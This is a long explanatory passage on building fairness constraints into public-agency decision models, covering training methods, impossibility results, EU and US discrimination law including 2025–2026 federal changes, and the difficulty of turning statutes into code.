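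The method covers many measures of fairness, including the share flagged, the false positive share and the false positive rate. It does not cover the false discovery rate, because that rate is a share of the people the model flags, and that group changes whenever the model changes.

In tests on four datasets, including US income records and data on reoffending, the reductions method matched or beat reweighting, relabelling of past cases and group thresholds. Nearly all the methods greatly reduced the gap without losing much accuracy, though reweighting often left substantial gaps.

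Later work has extended the guarantees. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) adapts the algorithm to models that choose among more than two outcomes, such as pay, refuse or refer to a caseworker. *FIFA* (2022) changes the loss so that fairness carries over better from training data to new cases when some kinds of case are rare. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) supplies a theory of how well constraints carry over when they require exact equality, whereas earlier theory dealt with limits ("no more than two points"). All of these methods still need enough cases from each group.

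### Different thresholds for different groups

An agency can also train the most accurate model possible and then set a separate threshold for each group. To equalize false positive shares, the benefit office would set A's threshold at 20% and B's at 50%, and draw lots among the people exactly at each threshold. This gives the same result as the constrained solution above.

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) found that setting group thresholds on the single most accurate model matched or beat all the alternatives in every case, whatever gap in error rates they allowed. Researchers had long assumed that such a simple method must be inferior. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on census and health survey data and compared 20 combinations of training method and fairness technique, including the reductions method. The norm was equal error rates, meaning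 similar false positive rates and similar detection rates for every group.

This seems to contradict Agarwal and colleagues, who found that thresholds sometimes reduced accuracy more than their method did. Cruz and Hardt identify two flaws in earlier comparisons. Researchers had usually required exact equality from the threshold method but allowed other methods a small gap, and had compared methods that used different underlying models. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt chose new thresholds for every fair model without applying the constraint, which showed how accurate its scores were. They then compared the methods at the same size of gap.

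Cruz and Hardt's result fits the theory. If a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, they already contain nearly all the information the data hold about each person, and the norm affects only where to set the cutoff. The result is strong evidence about data in rows and columns, which benefit offices and tax authorities mostly have, but Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text.

The result may help agencies that buy their models, since the threshold is often the only thing they control, but it depends on starting with the most accurate model available. The Ontario college in the earlier simulation could adjust only its supplier's scores, and it had less success. If a supplier's model ranks people in one group poorly, thresholds can equalise the errors only by allowing more errors.

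Separate thresholds also require the agency to know each person's group when it makes a decision. Reweighting and the reductions method need that information only for the training data. An agency that does not record ethnicity could not set separate thresholds by ethnicity even if the law allowed it.

### Models that come with a stated confidence

With all these methods, the agency can still end up with a model that breaks the norm in use, and nobody will have said how likely that is. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, therefore place the condition on the training algorithm itself. Let *D* be the training data, *a*(*D*) the model that the algorithm produces from it, and *g* a measure of bad behaviour that is above zero when the model breaks the norm. The algorithm must satisfy

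$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

If δ is 0.05, the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of returning a model that breaks the norm. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Other researchers usually cite a version from 2019.

A typical Seldonian algorithm uses one part of its data to find a promising model and the other to test whether that model satisfies the norm. The test accounts for chance, so a model that satisfies the norm on average in the test data can still fail. If it fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

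Thomas and colleagues tried this on the records of 43,303 university students, predicting their grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% confidence.

They also simulated treating a person with type 1 diabetes, using an algorithm that adjusted insulin doses based on past results. A standard algorithm often proposed doses that caused more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, even though its objective penalised those episodes. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials. It left the doses unchanged until it had the three to six months of data it needed to improve the treatment.

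Suppose the benefit office tests a model on 1,000 applications with known outcomes, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and measures a false positive share of 9.6% in both groups. With 95% confidence, B's true share could still exceed A's by up to about 3.8 percentage points. If the tolerance were two points, the algorithm would return no model. Even if the measured gap stayed at zero, the office would need about 3,700 test applications to certify a gap of at most two points, and nearly 15,000 to certify a gap of at most one. Most offices know the outcome only for applications they have investigated, so gathering that many could take years.

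A refusal is useful because it shows officials that their data cannot support the promise they want to make. But *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) points out that an algorithm could satisfy the formula by never returning a model, which would make it useless. The paper therefore also requires the algorithm to be almost certain to find an acceptable model, if one exists, once it has enough data. It extends the guarantee to delayed effects, such as changes in people's finances after a decision. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) applies the same approach to processed versions of a dataset that other developers use to build their own models.

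Agencies that buy their systems face a more basic problem. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but cannot regulate a model someone else has trained. The agency could still run a similar statistical test on a supplier's model before accepting it. If the model failed, the agency could reject it or ask for a better one, but could not repair it.

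The methods thus make quite different promises:

| Method | What it guarantees | For which data | What the agency needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | No link between group and label | The weighted training data | Group membership in the training data |
| Fixed penalty | No particular level of fairness | None | Control of training |
| Reductions | Close to the lowest error within the limits | The training data, and new cases with an extra margin | Control of training, and group membership in the training data |
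| Group thresholds | A gap within the tolerance | The data used to set the thresholds | Scores, and each person's group at the time of decision |
| Seldonian algorithm | A stated probability of obeying the norm, or no model | New cases from the same population | Control of training, and a lot of data |

Every guarantee that a constraint will hold for new cases assumes that future applicants resemble past ones. All the methods also assume that the labels are correct. If investigators have overlooked errors in group A for years, a model can satisfy a constraint on the recorded data while violating it in reality.

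### Systems that take a series of actions

So far the model has scored each application once. Other systems act repeatedly, and each action affects what happens next. For example, a benefit office might use reinforcement learning to train a system that handles overdue reviews. At each step it could send a reminder, ask for documents, phone the claimant or suspend the payments. The system learns a policy π, which is a rule for choosing the next action. A norm can enter as a limit on expected violations:

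$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t*, *c<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the action breaks the norm and 0 if it doesn't, and *d* is the limit. The discount γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. As before, a multiplier deducts a penalty from the reward for each violation.

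*Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a real legal duty of this kind. The IRS wants its audits to recover as much money as possible, but it also has to estimate how much tax goes unpaid across the whole population, and the White House budget office sets standards for the precision of such estimates. If the IRS audited only the taxpayers it most suspected, it would learn little about everyone else. The paper gives two versions of the goal, one that adds a weighted estimation error to the objective and one that maximises revenue subject to limits on the estimate's bias and variance. The second is closer to the duty because the standards set a required precision, not how much precision can be given up for more revenue.

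They also warn that methods from online advertising don't transfer easily to government. An advertiser knows within seconds whether someone clicked, but an audit can take years. A multiplier responds only to violations the system has recorded, so an agency could exceed its limit for a long time before the penalty rose.

A formal rule works differently, because it blocks a forbidden action before the system can take it. The office could write

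$$\Box\,(\text{suspend payments}\rightarrow\text{notice sent at least 14 days earlier})$$

where the box means "at every step". A separate program, which engineers call a shield, checks the rule before each action and removes suspension from the options if nobody has sent a notice in time. The system can still learn whatever it likes about the remaining actions.

A limit on averages protects people much less. If the office allows two unlawful suspensions per 1,000 cases and handles 50,000 cases a year, it can unlawfully suspend 100 people's payments and still meet the constraint. LaCroix and Bengio's argument suggests that training rewards the system for using the whole allowance. The system will use it where suspensions bring the greatest reward, which might be on claimants who rarely appeal. If one of them did appeal, the office could not defend the suspension by citing the low average.

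Setting *d* to zero would in theory prohibit violations altogether, since an average of zero means there are none. But the office can only estimate the average from a sample. If it found no violations in 3,000 test cases, it could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about one in 1,000, or 50 people a year.

A shield cannot replace a constraint on group averages, though, because no single investigation makes two groups' false positive shares unequal. A shield also works only for rules that a program can check against recorded facts. If the office's records wrongly show that a notice was sent, the shield will allow the suspension.

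## Which mathematical condition does equality law require?

Developers can train a model to keep almost any gap between groups within a limit, but someone has to decide which gap. The benefit office could equalise the false positive share, the false positive rate or the false discovery rate, and each would send different people to investigators. Neither European nor American equality law specifies any of these measures. Equalising all three is usually impossible, so the office has to choose.

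### The impossibility result

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program was nearly twice as likely to rate Black people high risk as white people. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this equal reliability made unequal error rates unavoidable.

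The proof rests on an equation that holds for any group. Here *p* is the base rate, PPV is the precision (the share of flagged people who truly have the outcome, or one minus the false discovery rate), FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the miss rate, the share of true cases that the model misses:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of *N* people, the model correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR). Multiplying this number by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by *N*(1 − *p*), the number of people without the outcome, gives the false positive rate. For group B at the benefit office, the rate is 0.25 × 1 × 0.75 = 18.75%, as before.

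If a model has the same precision and miss rate in two groups, their false positive rates can differ only through *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the group's base rate. With base rates of 10% and 20%, the second group's false positive rate must be 2.25 times the first's. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 Florida defendants, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. All three measures can be equal across groups only if the base rates are equal, or if the model produces no false positives or no true positives.

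Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. One of their conditions is calibration: of the people in each group who score 30%, 30% should have the outcome. The others are that people with the outcome should have the same average score *v* in both groups, and that people without it should have the same average score *u*. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

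$$p=p\,v+(1-p)\,u,\qquad\text{or}\qquad (1-p)\,u=p\,(1-v)$$

If *u* and *v* are the same in both groups, this can hold for two different base rates only when *u* = 0 and *v* = 1, which is perfect prediction. The result holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to caseworkers' estimates.

The theorem does not say that narrowing one gap must widen another. Suppose the benefit office finds better data and trains a more accurate model, which also flags 160 people:

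| | Present model, A | Present model, B | Better model, A | Better model, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 40 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 8.3% | 18.8% | 6.9% | 12.5% |
| Miss rate | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| False discovery rate | 60% | 50% | 45.5% | 40% |

All three gaps have shrunk, one of them to zero. An office that can move thresholds but can't improve its model is more likely to have to widen one gap to narrow another.

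The theorem also concerns exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners rarely need this and may accept a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. With such tolerances, they found many possible models that nearly equalised precision, the miss rate and the false positive rate, even when base rates differed moderately. Experiments on five real datasets supported their analysis. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that the tolerances can't all shrink towards zero unless base rates become nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect, but that result still allows many models with tolerances of a few points.

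How reassuring this is depends on whether the office measures a gap as a difference or as a ratio. Suppose a model has a precision of 70% and a miss rate of 50% in both groups, and the base rates are 10% in group A and 20% in group B. Its false positive rates are then 2.4% and 5.4%. The gap of three points would fall within many tolerances, but an honest applicant from group B is still 2.25 times as likely to face an investigation as one from group A. Bell and colleagues found that near-equality is often easier when an agency can select only a few people. This may be partly because all the false positive rates are then low, so the differences between them are small too.

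### Indirect discrimination in EU law

EU law prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, regardless of intent. The concept of indirect discrimination came from the United States, as *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) recounts. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court prohibited hiring requirements that excluded Black applicants and had no proven connection to the job.

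*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) examines how European courts apply the rule. A claimant has to show that a practice harms or is likely to harm people, that the harm falls significantly on a protected group, and that others in a similar situation fare better. The burden of proof then moves to the organisation, which can either show that the difference has nothing to do with the protected characteristic or justify the practice.

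Each of these steps involves a judgement that affects the figures. One is who belongs in the comparison. The Court of Justice looks at everyone the disputed rule can affect, but people can disagree about how far a rule reaches. The benefit office might compare all applicants, while a claimant might compare only families with children. Combinations of characteristics are even harder to assess. In *Parris* (2016), a man could not get a survivor's pension for his partner because they had not entered a civil partnership before he turned 60, although the law did not yet allow one at that time. The court considered his age and sexual orientation separately and refused to recognise discrimination arising only from the two together. An audit of older gay men as a group could therefore reveal a real disadvantage that this ruling does not cover.

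The courts have not measured disadvantage consistently either. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice recommended comparing the proportions of men and women who could and could not meet a requirement. In that case 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could meet it, and the court thought the difference too small to suggest discrimination. In *Gerster* (1997), the court looked only at the group that lost out, part-time civil servants in Bavaria, and relied on 87% of them being women. In *Schnorbus* (2000), it needed no statistics, because only men had to do military service and a rule favouring people who had done it therefore obviously favoured men.

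Looking only at the people a rule harms can miss disproportionate harm to a minority. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 Black employees, and a rule harms 10 of each. The rule harms every Black employee and a tenth of the white employees, but a court that asks whether most of those harmed are Black would see no problem, because only half are.

The organisation's justification must then pass a proportionality test. The practice needs a legitimate aim, and the means must be "appropriate and necessary", in the wording that *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes from EU law. Recovering public money is a legitimate aim, but the benefit office would also have to show that its model finds errors and that the office could not find them less harmfully. A disparity that is acceptable when a flag leads to a short letter might be unacceptable when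 it stops someone's rent money. As *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) points out, a system can therefore be lawful or unlawful regardless of how well it does on a fairness metric.

Wachter and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this assessment. Legislators deliberately left judges to decide which groups to compare, what kinds of evidence to accept and how large a disparity to allow, because judges can consider local history and the seriousness of the harm. A developer who fixes a threshold in code takes that decision away from them. This is a convincing argument against software that certifies its own legality. It is less useful to an agency that must train a model before any court has ruled, because a model without a fairness constraint also produces some disparity, for which the agency is responsible.

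### Calculating conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues still want courts to use statistics. They suggest a standard form of evidence, conditional demographic disparity, which compares people who share some relevant characteristic *R*. Let *D<sub>R</sub>* be the protected group's share of the people with *R* who lose out, and *A<sub>R</sub>* its share of those with *R* who do not. There is a disparity against the group if *D<sub>R</sub>* is greater than *A<sub>R</sub>*.

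At the benefit office, the unfavorable outcome is being flagged. Suppose self-employed people make more errors because their income is harder to report, and half of group B is self-employed.

| | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | B's share of those flagged | B's share of those not flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 20 of 50 | 45 of 100 | 69.2% | 64.7% | 4.5 points |
| Employees | 80 of 750 | 15 of 100 | 15.8% | 11.3% | 4.5 points |
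| Everyone | 100 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 37.5% | 16.7% | 20.8 points |

The gap among all applicants is 20.8 points, but the average gap within the two kinds of applicant, weighted by their numbers, is only 4.5 points. Most of the original gap therefore arises because the model flags self-employed people more often and group B contains more of them.

Sometimes the gap changes direction. In well-known admissions figures from the University of California, Berkeley, women made up 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In the figures weighted by department, women made up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected.

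The result depends on the choice of *R*, which Wachter and colleagues leave to the courts. If the benefit office compared only people with the same number of past investigations, it could hide the effects of earlier prejudice. More basically, *R* may be the rule in dispute. In *Bilka* (1986), a German department store excluded part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme. Comparing part-time women with part-time men would have shown no disparity, since the rule excluded both, but the case was about that exclusion. The benefit office would similarly have to justify flagging so many self-employed people before it relied on the lower figure.

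Testing many characteristics will turn up some disparities by chance. Wachter and colleagues therefore advise testing a single group only if there was already reason to suspect a problem, and otherwise using an average across groups. They present the measure as a description for judges to weigh and set no threshold for passing.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths ratio

US law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, which depends on effects. The fullest rules are in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, including government jobs. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes the three steps of a disparate impact case. First, the worker shows that a neutral practice has unequal effects. The employer then shows that the practice is job-related and serves a business need. The worker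 can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer equally well.

Computer scientists often reduce the legal doctrines of discrimination to formulas. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) criticises the habit of equating disparate treatment with any use of a protected variable, and disparate impact with any unequal outcome. An unequal outcome is only the first step in a disparate impact case.

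The best-known number in this field is the four-fifths ratio, from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of the highest rate for any group as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio is a rule of thumb, and a practice that meets it can still be unlawful.

The ratio also depends on what counts as selection. If the benefit office counts people who are not flagged, the rates are 87.5% in group A and 70% in group B, so the ratio is exactly 0.80 and the office passes. If it counts people who are flagged, the rates are 12.5% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.42 and the office fails. The rule was written for hiring, where selection is the good outcome, and it works poorly when most people get the good outcome.

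Combining data from different decisions can create the appearance of bias, as it did at Berkeley, or conceal bias. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found significant adverse impact in individual job positions that disappeared in the overall figures, and it recommends that auditors calculate the ratio for each position.

### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

For a trained model, the alternative is usually another model. The more accurate model in the first table would be an ideal example. It finds 90 errors instead of 70, wrongly flags 70 people instead of 90, and flags 25% of group B instead of 30%. An office that refused to adopt it without a good reason would find that decision hard to defend.

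The earlier example of constrained training is less clear, because the office could equalise false positive shares only by finding 63.6 errors instead of 70. Whether that serves the agency equally well depends on how strictly a court reads "equally". *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports that the US housing department has at one point said an alternative should not fail merely because it costs somewhat more.

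Sceptics object that the search might never end, because someone can always train one more model that might be slightly fairer. *Statistical Guarantees* formally defines a sufficient search and gives a procedure for showing that a developer has met that definition. This would help a careful agency defend itself, but it helps a claimant less, because the claimant has to prove that an alternative exists and usually has neither the training data nor the model.

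### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set the goal of eliminating disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order could change what federal agencies enforce and what their regulations require, but it could not repeal Title VII.

The change is greatest under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money, including many state and local benefit offices. Its rules on effects came from departments' regulations, so the departments could withdraw them. The Transportation and Labor departments did so in June and July 2026 (Mondaq, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, 2026), and the Education Department did the same for schools (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In September a federal court in Louisiana set aside the Justice Department's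 and the Environmental Protection Agency's rules nationwide (Legal 500, *Louisiana District Court Vacates Nationwide Environmental Justice Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). Private individuals have been unable to sue to enforce such rules since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). A person disadvantaged by a federally funded benefit model will therefore often have no federal claim based on effects alone, though state law may offer one.

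Title VII still provides for disparate impact claims, but the executive branch now reads it narrowly. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the existing guidelines were unconstitutional because they pushed employers to base decisions on race. Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) describes the limits this reading places on claims. An employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. The worker must prove that this specific practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative. Almost any competently trained model would meet the employer's requirement, since training selects for a statistical connection with the target, so a worker might do better to argue that the employer chose a bad target.

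The opinion does not bind courts. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that it misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute. Legal Theory Blog summarises their reply in *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

The four-fifths ratio may soon lose its federal status. In October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The commission planned for the rule to take effect in January 2027. The federal personnel office had already removed references to the guidelines from its civil service rules. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed ending the reports in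 which employers, including state and local governments, break down their workforce by race and sex. Without this data, disparities would be harder to detect under any legal theory.

Workers can still sue under Title VII, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that some states have strengthened their own laws. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) reports that federal agencies that dropped their disparate-impact rules said data on disparities could help prove intentional discrimination. An agency that stopped measuring disparities would therefore still face legal risk and would know less about it.

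### Using race or sex in training

Even if an office leaves a protected characteristic out of the data, as Amsterdam did, other facts can still act as proxies for it. Suppose 200 of the benefit office's 1,000 applicants have recently moved home, and 120 of those 200 belong to group B. Of the 800 who have not moved, 80 belong to group B. In the office's records, the risk of an error is 9%, plus 10 percentage points for people who have moved and another 5 percentage points for people in group B.

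A model without data on group membership gives movers a score of 9 + 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 22% and everyone else 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5%. Moving home seems to add 12.5 points instead of 10. The extra 2.5 points arise only because movers more often belong to group B, but they are also added to the scores of movers from group A. The office can't find or remove these extra points unless it knows who belongs to which group.

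Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie proposed a remedy in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2019). Developers train the model with group membership included, so that it learns separate effects:

$$\text{score}=\alpha+\beta x+\gamma r$$

Here *x* stands for the ordinary facts, and *r* is 1 for members of group B and 0 for others. When the model scores real applicants, it uses the population average of *r*, 0.2, for everyone. Movers then score 9 + 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 20% and everyone else scores 10%, so moving adds only its own 10 points. In Yang and Dobbie's other version, developers train the model on white people only and apply it to everybody, so that the facts cannot stand in for race. They tested both versions on pretrial decisions in New York City and found that nearly every fact in the data was correlated with race. Both versions would have led to fewer detentions of Black defendants than common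 algorithms.

The method lowers group B's average score only from 17% to 16%, because people in B still move more often. The new scores underestimate the risk in B if the recorded 5-point difference is real, but are closer to the truth if it comes from harsher investigations in the past. If investigators were too suspicious of anyone who had moved, the 10 points are too high, and the method does not correct them.

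The constitutional objection is that the government would still classify people by race to build the model, and would choose a formula for its racial effects. In 2023 the Supreme Court largely barred universities from considering race in admissions and said that race may not count against anyone. Here, the correction raises the score from 9.5% to 10% for the 800 people who have not moved, 720 of whom belong to group A. Some of them might face an investigation they would otherwise have avoided.

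Yang and Dobbie wrote before that ruling, but they answered this kind of objection. Under their method, two applicants with the same ordinary facts get the same score whatever their race, while the supposedly blind model adds a penalty for a fact associated with race. An earlier case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), gives them some support. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the city's refusal to use the results as neutral on its face. The Supreme Court nevertheless held it unlawful, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have exposed it to disparate impact liability. But the Court distinguished discarding results from designing a fair test before anyone takes it, and training a model is more like designing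 a test.

A pending case may affect how far that argument goes. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to admissions criteria in Montgomery County, Maryland, that do not mention race but that parents say were meant to change the racial mix of selective schools. *Can Public Schools Try to Boost Diversity?* (Walsh, 2026) explains that appeals courts disagree about what such parents must prove. Suppose a group makes up 30% of applicants and its share of places falls from 45% to 35% under new criteria. Its members could not win in two circuits, because the group's share of places is still larger than its share of applicants, but they might win in two others. The Court's answer could also affect an agency that chooses between two race-blind models because of their racial effects.

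Even critics of disparate impact accept that hidden proxies are a problem. *The Future of Disparate Impact* (VerBruggen 2026), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, welcomes the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion but proposes letting people challenge an algorithm that distorts job-related facts into proxies for protected characteristics. The extra 2.5 points for moving home would be such a distortion. This reform would also require data on group membership to detect such distortions, and the most literal form of race-blindness excludes that data.

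Sex raises a similar question, although US courts review official distinctions by sex less strictly than those by race. An accurate generalisation about one sex is not by itself a defence. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), a public utility had made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII, since the law protects individuals and many women do not live as long as the average man.

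No court has settled which training methods are lawful, but their legal risks differ. Separate score thresholds by race carry the most risk in the United States, because two people with the same score can get different decisions. In the EU, separate thresholds would probably be direct discrimination unless a specific law allowed them, and it is unclear whether permission to process sensitive data to correct bias is enough. Using group membership only during training is easier to defend, and using it only to test a finished model is easier still.

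### What statistics can show in court

In the EU, a well-chosen statistic can help shift the burden of proof to the agency, and under Title VII it can establish the first step of a disparate impact claim. Statistics can also help the agency, for example by showing that most of a disparity comes from a factor the agency can justify. Testing two models on the same cases can show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. But no statistic can establish that an aim is legitimate, that a burden is proportionate or that a court has compared the right groups.

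People who bring a complaint on their own also have difficulty finding out how a model treats others. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that a customer who is refused a loan by a bank's algorithm cannot see whether it also refuses a disproportionate number of women. EU law helps a little, but only if people already suspect the model, because a court may draw an adverse inference when an organisation refuses to disclose relevant information.

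Suppose an honest applicant from group B learns that the benefit office wrongly flags people like her at 2.25 times the rate in group A. This is good evidence about the model, but it doesn't prove that the disparity caused her own investigation. The better model would still wrongly flag 20 people in her group, and she might be one of them. To overturn a decision about her own benefits, she would do better to show that her application was correct.

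An employer cannot defeat an individual's claim by pointing to good overall figures either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state welfare agency gave its employees a written test for promotion. 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. The agency then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones, and argued that the final result was fair. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Black employees who had failed the test had still lost their own chance of promotion.

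## How far can legal rules be turned into exact specifications?

Equality law leaves judges to decide which groups to compare and how large a disparity to allow. Much other law binding a benefit office leaves similar decisions open. For example, a statute might let the office stop someone's payments if she misses an appointment without "good cause". A computer can apply that rule only after someone has defined good cause or collected past decisions from which a model can learn it.

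### What makes a rule hard to specify

Vague terms are the most familiar obstacle. A heart attack is clearly a "good cause" for missing an appointment and a television programme clearly isn't, but a late bus may or may not be. Micklitz, Pollicino and colleagues (2021), in *Regulation and Policy*, recount the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's explanation that legislators write rules with typical situations in mind, so an official has to choose between competing interests when a situation arises that they did not foresee. A programmer who defines good cause as "a medical certificate or a delay of over 30 minutes" makes that choice in advance for everyone.

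Discretion complicates specification even when a rule is clear. Police officers commonly let drivers exceed a 50 mph speed limit by 5 or 10 mph, for example. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that some laws rest on an unstated assumption that officials will enforce them leniently. A camera that fines every driver above 50 mph makes the law harsher without changing its wording.

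Exceptions can be ambiguous in ways that readers rarely notice. Suppose a statute requires the office to pay a benefit unless the claimant has savings of more than $10,000. Let *S* mean that she has such savings and *P* that the office pays her. The statute could mean either of these:

$$\neg S\rightarrow P\qquad\text{or}\qquad(\neg S\rightarrow P)\ \text{and}\ (S\rightarrow\neg P)$$

On the first reading, the office must pay people with less savings but may also pay others, perhaps in an emergency. On the second, it must refuse everyone else. A programmer has to pick one reading, though a caseworker may never need to decide which is right.

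Two duties can also conflict. EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and most scholars think it also gives them a right to at least a limited explanation when they contest an automated decision. Suppose the office tells a claimant that the model would not have flagged her if she had sent two more payslips. If the office then erases other people's records and retrains the model, that explanation may no longer be true. Hanson and colleagues cite experiments that confirm this trade-off.

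Some rights concern how the office reaches a decision rather than what it decides. Suppose two systems stop the same people's payments and make the same errors, but only one gives claimants a chance to reply first. It may be the only lawful one of the two, but measuring outcomes can't show the difference. A program can check that someone sent a notice, but not that an official considered the claimant's reply with an open mind.

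Finally, the law can change after training. If the savings limit rises to $15,000, a programmer can change one number in a conventional program, but a trained model still reflects the old limit. Courts can also change what a rule means without altering its text. Hanson and colleagues therefore warn that a measure of a model's legality that was useful during development may be less meaningful later.

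### One speed limit and 52 programs

A speed limit seems to avoid most of these problems. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave 52 programmers the recording and the speed limits along the route. Each programmer worked alone and wrote a program to count violations and issue mock tickets.

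The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the work. One group had to apply the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group received a spoken briefing and a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013).

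*Strict-ish liability?*, published by Practical Ethics, reports that programs given the same speed readings from a car ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every reading above the limit. The law did not define a single offence of speeding in terms of sensor readings, because no police officer had ever measured a driver's speed continuously. Suppose the sensor takes one reading per second and the driver spends five minutes at 3 mph over the limit. A program that counts every reading would issue 300 tickets, one that counts unbroken periods would issue one, and one that tolerates an excess of 5 mph would issue none. The car also exceeded the limit on hills when its cruise control was set exactly to the limit, so a driver who was trying to obey could still get a ticket.

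These were students with no legal training, and an agency whose lawyers worked with its programmers would probably get more consistent results. The researchers thought that programs would vary widely unless the responsible authority took precautions, such as writing a specification and testing the software rigorously. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that they also cautioned against leaving the coding of laws to outside firms, because seemingly minor details required decisions by someone with authority to make rules. All but one of the programmers said they would not like to drive on roads policed by their own programs, and the one who said she would wanted a secret exemption for herself.

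### Coding the same statute more than once

Law graduates might agree more than engineering students on how to turn legislation into code. Witt, Huggins, Governatori and Buckley asked three legally trained research assistants, all of whom had done this kind of work before, to independently code parts of Australia's Copyright Act.

They used a formal language designed for rules with exceptions, called defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that it can express duties and permissions, and "defeasible" means that a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one. Two simplified rules from the Act look like this:

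$$r_1:\ \text{person does not own the copyright}\Rightarrow\text{must not copy the work}$$

$$r_2:\ \text{fair dealing for research}\Rightarrow\text{may copy the work}$$

A student who copies a page for her thesis may satisfy the conditions of both rules. If the coder adds a priority, $r_2>r_1$, the program concludes that she may copy it. Without a priority, it reaches no conclusion. Priorities handle exceptions and some conflicts between rules, but a person still has to decide whether copying the page was "fair".

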